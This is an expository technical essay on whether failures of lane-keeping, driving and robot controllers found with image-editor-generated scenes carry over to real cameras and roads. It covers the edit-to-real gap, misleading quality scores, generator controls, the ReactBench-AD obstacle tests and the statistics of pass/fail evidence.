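Suppose a lane-keeping controller leaves its lane on a street that an image editor has made look like night. The tester wants to conclude that the controller fails at night. This conclusion needs five premises, and the table shows what the tester can still claim when one of them is missing.

| Premise | Without it, the test shows only that |
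|---|---|
| The image shows the condition | the controller fails on some altered image, perhaps a gloomy afternoon |
| The tester knows the correct action | the controller's output changed |
| A real camera would record something similar in the respects the controller uses | the controller fails on this generator's version of night |
| The controller fails on the image | the controller coped with these images |
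| The failure survives closed-loop operation | the controller gives wrong commands on single frames |

All five premises have to hold for a failure, so small doubts about each one compound. The tester observes the failure directly, which leaves four premises open to doubt. If each of these held for 90% of the recorded failures, independently of the others, all four would hold for 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the generator's rendering caused half of the failures, the figure would drop to 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36%. Even a failure that meets all five premises shows only that the controller can fail at night on streets like the tested ones, not how often it would.

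A semantic validator and human checks can support the premises about the condition and the correct action, and a simulator can show whether the failure still occurs when the controller runs in closed loop. The premise about the real camera is the hardest to support because the tester usually lacks photographs of the same street at night, which is the main reason to generate images.

### What has to match

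Only part of the edit-to-real gap matters for a given test. If g is the generated night image, r the photograph a real camera would have taken, and π the controller, the premise requires

π(g) ≈ π(r)

and not g ≈ r. The sky in g can be quite wrong without affecting a lane-keeping network that ignores the sky. The same image could be a poor test for a system that also reads traffic lights.

Some differences between generated and real images make the generated image too easy for the controller. A camera usually needs a longer exposure at night, which blurs nearby road markings when the car is moving. At 20 m/s, a car travels 2 centimetres during a 1-millisecond exposure and 40 centimetres during a 20-millisecond one. An editor that makes a night image from a sharp afternoon frame may leave the markings sharp. Other differences, such as a faint texture that the generator adds to the tarmac,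 make the image too hard.

People can easily overlook such a texture. A simple controller might compute its steering angle as a weighted sum of the 196,608 numbers in a 256 × 256 colour image, where every weight is plus or minus 0.0001 degrees per brightness level. Nobody would notice if each number changed by one level out of 256. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the angle typically moves by √196,608 × 0.0001, or about 0.04 degrees. If every change pushes the steering the same way, the angle moves by almost 20 degrees. Both altered images have the same average squared difference from the original, so a quality score based on that difference is the same for both.

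Real networks are not weighted sums, and a generator's texture would be unlikely to line up with the weights this perfectly unless the search had followed the controller's gradients. But in this example, a split of 55% of the changes pushing one way and 45% the other would be enough to move the angle by about 2 degrees.

Driving models learn to depend on such details. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) reports that a driving model trained on simulator images overfitted to artefacts specific to the simulator and failed in the real world. The same driving model completed several runs on small and large vehicles, indoors and outdoors, when a diffusion model adapted the images.

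### Realism ratings and quality scores

Researchers often cite ratings as evidence that their images are realistic. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) presents LanEvil++, a set of simulated road scenes for testing lane perception. People gave 150 of its images an average naturalness score of 3.89, compared with 3.98 for 150 real ones. Two vision-language driving models gave averages of 4.23 and 4.32. The scores are close, but none of them come from the lane detectors under test.

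In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the team trained lane-detection models on real images, on LanEvil++, or on LanEvil++ followed by 100 real images, then tested them on both kinds of image. The team called the remaining gap acceptable and found that the 100 real images narrowed it. The detectors therefore still had something to learn from real photographs, although the raters had hardly distinguished the two sets.

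The clearest evidence that quality scores can mislead comes from a related problem. Some robot policies receive a goal image, a picture of how the scene should look once the task is done. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) used nine image generators to produce goal images and gave them to two fixed policies in CALVIN, a simulated table-top environment. The table shows five of the generators with one policy, GR-MG. SGE-Goal is the team's own method, applied to two open image editors.

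| Generator | Team's quality rank (lower is better) | I2I-Bench quality score (higher is better) | Success, one step | Success, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGE-Goal (FLUX.1 Kontext) | 3.18 | 0.616 | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| SGE-Goal (FLUX.2 klein) | 3.41 | 0.626 | 71.8% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 2.65 | 0.707 | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.09 | 0.716 | 60.2% | 3.4% |
| SuSIE | 7.86 | 0.407 | 55.8% | 1.0% |

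Gemini scored highest on the team's quality measure and GPT scored highest on I2I-Bench, but the robot succeeded more often with either version of SGE-Goal. Chatterjee and colleagues then broke quality down into 15 parts. The robot's success correlated strongly with whether the picture showed the right object being moved (rank correlations of 0.92 under GR-MG and 0.95 under the other policy), but weakly with photorealism (0.25 and 0.07).

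Both overall quality scores still had a correlation of about 0.67 with success, so they separated bad generators from good ones and misranked mainly the generators near the top. With only nine generators, the correlations are also imprecise. The approximate 95% interval around a correlation of 0.25, for example, runs from −0.5 to 0.8. SGE-Goal also had the advantage of training on CALVIN images. In a second simulator, SIMPLER-Bridge, Gemini came first in both the team's quality ranking and robot success, with 12 successes in 96 episodes compared with 10 for the better version of SGE-Goal. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

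The study also concerns goal images rather than failure tests. A goal image tells the policy where an object should end up, so the object's position matters most. In a failure test, the generated image replaces the camera's view, and texture or lighting may matter much more, so it would be wrong to conclude that photorealism is irrelevant there. The study does show that a score can rank generators wrongly for a particular use. A tester can find this out only by comparing the score with the behaviour of the system that receives the images.

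### Separating the generator's share

A simple control is to pass the original frame through the generator without asking for any change. Suppose a controller fails on 2% of original frames, 9% of frames redrawn this way and 25% of frames edited to show night. Redrawing then accounts for 7 of the 23 additional percentage points, and the request for night accounts for the other 16. Redrawing hardly affected the image classifiers tested in LANCE, but a controller that has to locate a thin lane line may be more sensitive to it.

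The 16 points may still include failures caused by mistakes that the generator makes only in larger edits. To check, the tester can also test an edit of similar size that shouldn't affect the driving, such as repainting all the buildings. If the controller fails on 20% of those frames, night has little to do with most of the failures.

Repeating the test with another generator helps if the two make different mistakes. If each one causes a false failure on 10% of frames, independently of the other, both do so on only 1%. But many editors are versions of Stable Diffusion and share its decoder. Two such editors could distort the same distant lane line and, in the worst case, produce false failures on the same 10% of frames. It's better to choose generators with different designs, or to compare a generator with ordinary computer graphics.

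An independent detector can check whether an inserted object is recognisable, but not whether it looks real, since Mütze and colleagues' detector also responded to nearly all of their plain white ovals. Requiring the detector to identify the right class, such as "person", is a stricter check. When the change is night or fog, there is no inserted object to detect, so the tester has to rely on people or a vision-language model.

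Only real images of the condition can directly test the premise about the camera, but they don't have to cover every generated scene. If the streets are similar, even 50 photographs from one wet night would show whether the controller makes similar errors on real and generated wet nights. Majumdar and colleagues were able to go further in RoboART's hardware trials because they could recreate most of their conditions in the laboratory.

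Pairing test cases makes it easier to isolate the cause of a difference in any of these comparisons. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, matches each route that has an unfamiliar situation with an ordinary route at the same location with the same traffic. A difference in driving can then be attributed to the unfamiliar situation rather than, for example, a difficult bend. However, both routes are simulated, and *Fail2Drive* doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

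### Obstacles inserted into real driving scenes

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these controls together. It tests whether driving models react when a pedestrian or a stationary car appears in their path. Four of the six models build on vision-language models and two on video generators. All six use camera images to plan a path for the next few seconds.

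The team rendered the inserted people and cars from 3D models in Blender, a computer graphics program, rather than generating them with a diffusion model. They then pasted these objects into real camera frames at the correct position and size. The software estimated the ground surface from LiDAR data, added a contact shadow, hid any part of the object that was behind something closer, and matched the object's blur, noise and colour to the photograph. A final check confirmed that only pixels in the object and its shadow had changed, which is impossible with any method that redraws the whole image.

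Each object stands at, or walks to, the point the car's front bumper would reach after 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds if the car drove on as recorded. The team made 51,276 edited versions of 4,273 scenes. They scored each model's plans for the edited and original scenes against the same obstacle, so the difference in scores measures how much seeing the obstacle helped.

Seeing the obstacle helped very little. For four of the models, it raised the share of safe plans by at most 5.6 percentage points. The other two, versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, did better when they had more time. But even in the best case, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe.

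Theodoridis and colleagues acknowledge that the objects are not fully photorealistic and that the models might have dismissed them as artefacts. To check this, they used a separate object detector, which had to find a person or car at the right place in the edited image and not in the original. It found 99.3% of the objects visible to the front camera. This is good evidence that the images show an obstacle, but a driving model may use different features from the detector.

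The second check used 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. The team left the camera images unchanged and altered only the speed and past motion reported to the model, so that the car seemed about to hit the vehicle. They could test three models this way because those models use a single frame as input, so there were no earlier frames for the false speed to contradict.

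| Time to the vehicle | Safe plans, across the three models |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0% |
| 1.0 s | 0% |
| 1.5 s | 0–1% |
| 2.0 s | 23–29% |

The 0.5-second result is weak evidence about the models. A car that would cover a distance d in τ seconds is moving at d/τ and needs a deceleration of d/(2τ²) to stop within d. With d at least 5 metres and τ = 0.5, that is at least 10 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² the team assumes for hard braking. At 1.5 seconds, 3 m/s² would have been enough in every scene, but the models still almost never produced a safe plan, and pasted pixels can't explain those failures.

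This control covers cars better than pedestrians. In a single frame, a stationary car looks the same as a moving one, so a model may have planned as if the car would drive on. The Alpamayo models provide separate evidence about pedestrians because they write out their reasoning before planning. In the great majority of scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the text mentioned the pedestrian and changed to slowing down or stopping, but most plans didn't brake hard enough. When the text mentions the pedestrian, the model has not missed her or treated her as an editing mistake.

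The team also fine-tuned one model, ReCogDrive, on the edited scenes to brake for the inserted objects. Half of the edited examples showed the same objects safely beside the car's path, so that the model would not learn to brake at any sign of editing. After fine-tuning, the average share of safe plans on the 308 real scenes rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. What the model learned from pasted objects carried over to real vehicles, so it must use something the two have in common. This is close to what the premise about the camera requires, though again only for vehicles.

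The benchmark scores one plan at a time, so it doesn't show that the failures would persist in closed-loop operation. A car at 20 km/h that will reach a pedestrian in two seconds is about 11 metres away. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 1.9 metres to stop, so it could start braking as late as 1.65 seconds into the plan. A model that replans several times a second would have many more chances to react. The results support only the claim that these models' plans barely respond to an obstacle at short range, not that their cars would hit it.

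Theodoridis and colleagues report that planners also frequently drove into hazards that a text-conditioned editor had inserted from instructions in the ExceptionDrive benchmark. The two benchmarks create their hazards in completely different ways, so the same rendering mistake is unlikely to explain both results.

### What studies of the reality gap have measured

No general figure exists for the share of failures in generated scenes that also occur on the road, so a tester without such controls can't borrow one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. It maps what researchers have studied and doesn't calculate such a figure. Citing earlier experiments, it reports that failures found in simulation may transfer only partially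 to a physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same system.

The studies seldom trace a difference in the image through to its effect on the test result. Such a difference makes the result wrong only if it changes the system's behaviour and that change turns a pass into a failure or the reverse. The review sorts measurements into four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies use measurements from at least two groups, and three use all four. Even studies that use several groups may not link one to the next, and the review couldn't determine how many do.

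About three quarters of the studies propose a way to reduce the gap, 14 of them with diffusion models. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an improvement over the uncorrected simulator doesn't make the remaining gap acceptable. Better images may not change the system's behaviour, and a small timing error can reverse the result of a braking test that was close to the limit. They also warn that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with physical tests. The same applies to agreement between two image generators.

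The review distinguishes false alarms, where a system fails in simulation but not in reality, from false confidence, where it passes in simulation and fails in reality. It recommends running the same tests in both and publishing the full table of results. For example, a tester might have 100 streets, each with a generated night scene and a real drive after dark:

| | Fails on the real street | Passes on the real street | Total |
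|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in the generated scene | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Passes in the generated scene | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

In this invented example, the generated and real results agree on 78 streets, fewer than the 84 they would agree on if the generated test always reported a pass. The rows are more useful than this total. When the controller fails in a generated scene, it also fails on the real street 40% of the time, compared with 6% when it passes, so the generated scenes are good for showing where to look. But they miss a quarter of the real failures (4 of 16). An engineer could accept these errors when choosing streets for further trials, but not when approving the car for night driving.

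Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same distinction. Finding failures, comparing two versions of a system, deciding whether it passes, and estimating its risk on the road all need different evidence. A tester comparing two versions may not mind if every failure rate is 10 percentage points too high, because the difference between the versions stays the same.

### When no failure appears

Passing every generated test is weaker evidence when few of the images show the condition named in the prompt. If a controller passes on all 300 independent images, the upper 95% confidence limit for its failure rate on images of that kind is about 3/300, or 1%. But if the prompt was "heavy rain" and only 30 of the images show more than drizzle, the limit for heavy rain is about 10%. If none of the images show heavy rain, the test sets no limit for it.

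Generators are least reliable for the conditions a tester most needs. Song and colleagues conclude from their survey that text prompts can be unreliable when a scene depends on precise properties of an object, and that diffusion models generalise poorly to things underrepresented in their training data. The controller's training data probably have many of the same gaps, because spray from a truck at night, for example, is rare in any collection of photographs. The controller is therefore likely to be weak in the same conditions that the generator replaces with something more ordinary.

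A semantic validator can also hide failures by rejecting the hardest valid images. A tester should therefore report how many images the validator rejected for each condition, and have people look at a sample of them, before counting the passes.

More images from the same generator don't solve the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that tests with shared modelling errors are not independent evidence, and that repeated success is not evidence about conditions the tests left out. Even a single failure can be useful, because an engineer can try to reproduce it on a real road, whereas a pass gives the engineer nothing comparable to try.

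Prompts don't indicate how often each condition occurs on real roads, so a tester who wants a real-world failure rate has to get those frequencies from weather records or driving logs. The categories in the records also have to match what the images show. If the "rain" images show only drizzle but the weather records also count downpours as rain, the calculation applies the failure rate for drizzle to downpours too.

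Frequencies alone don't correct for the edit-to-real gap. For that, the tester needs paired results like those in the table above. Suppose the controller then fails in 300 of 1,000 new generated night scenes. Using the proportions from the table, the expected number of failures on the real streets is

300 × 12/30 + 700 × 4/70 = 120 + 40 = 160

or 16%, about half the rate in the generated scenes. This estimate rests on only 16 real failures, and it assumes that the new streets, the generator and the controller are like those in the paired tests. Retraining the controller on generated night images could break that assumption. The controller might improve much more in the generated tests than on real streets, and only new drives after dark would reveal the difference.
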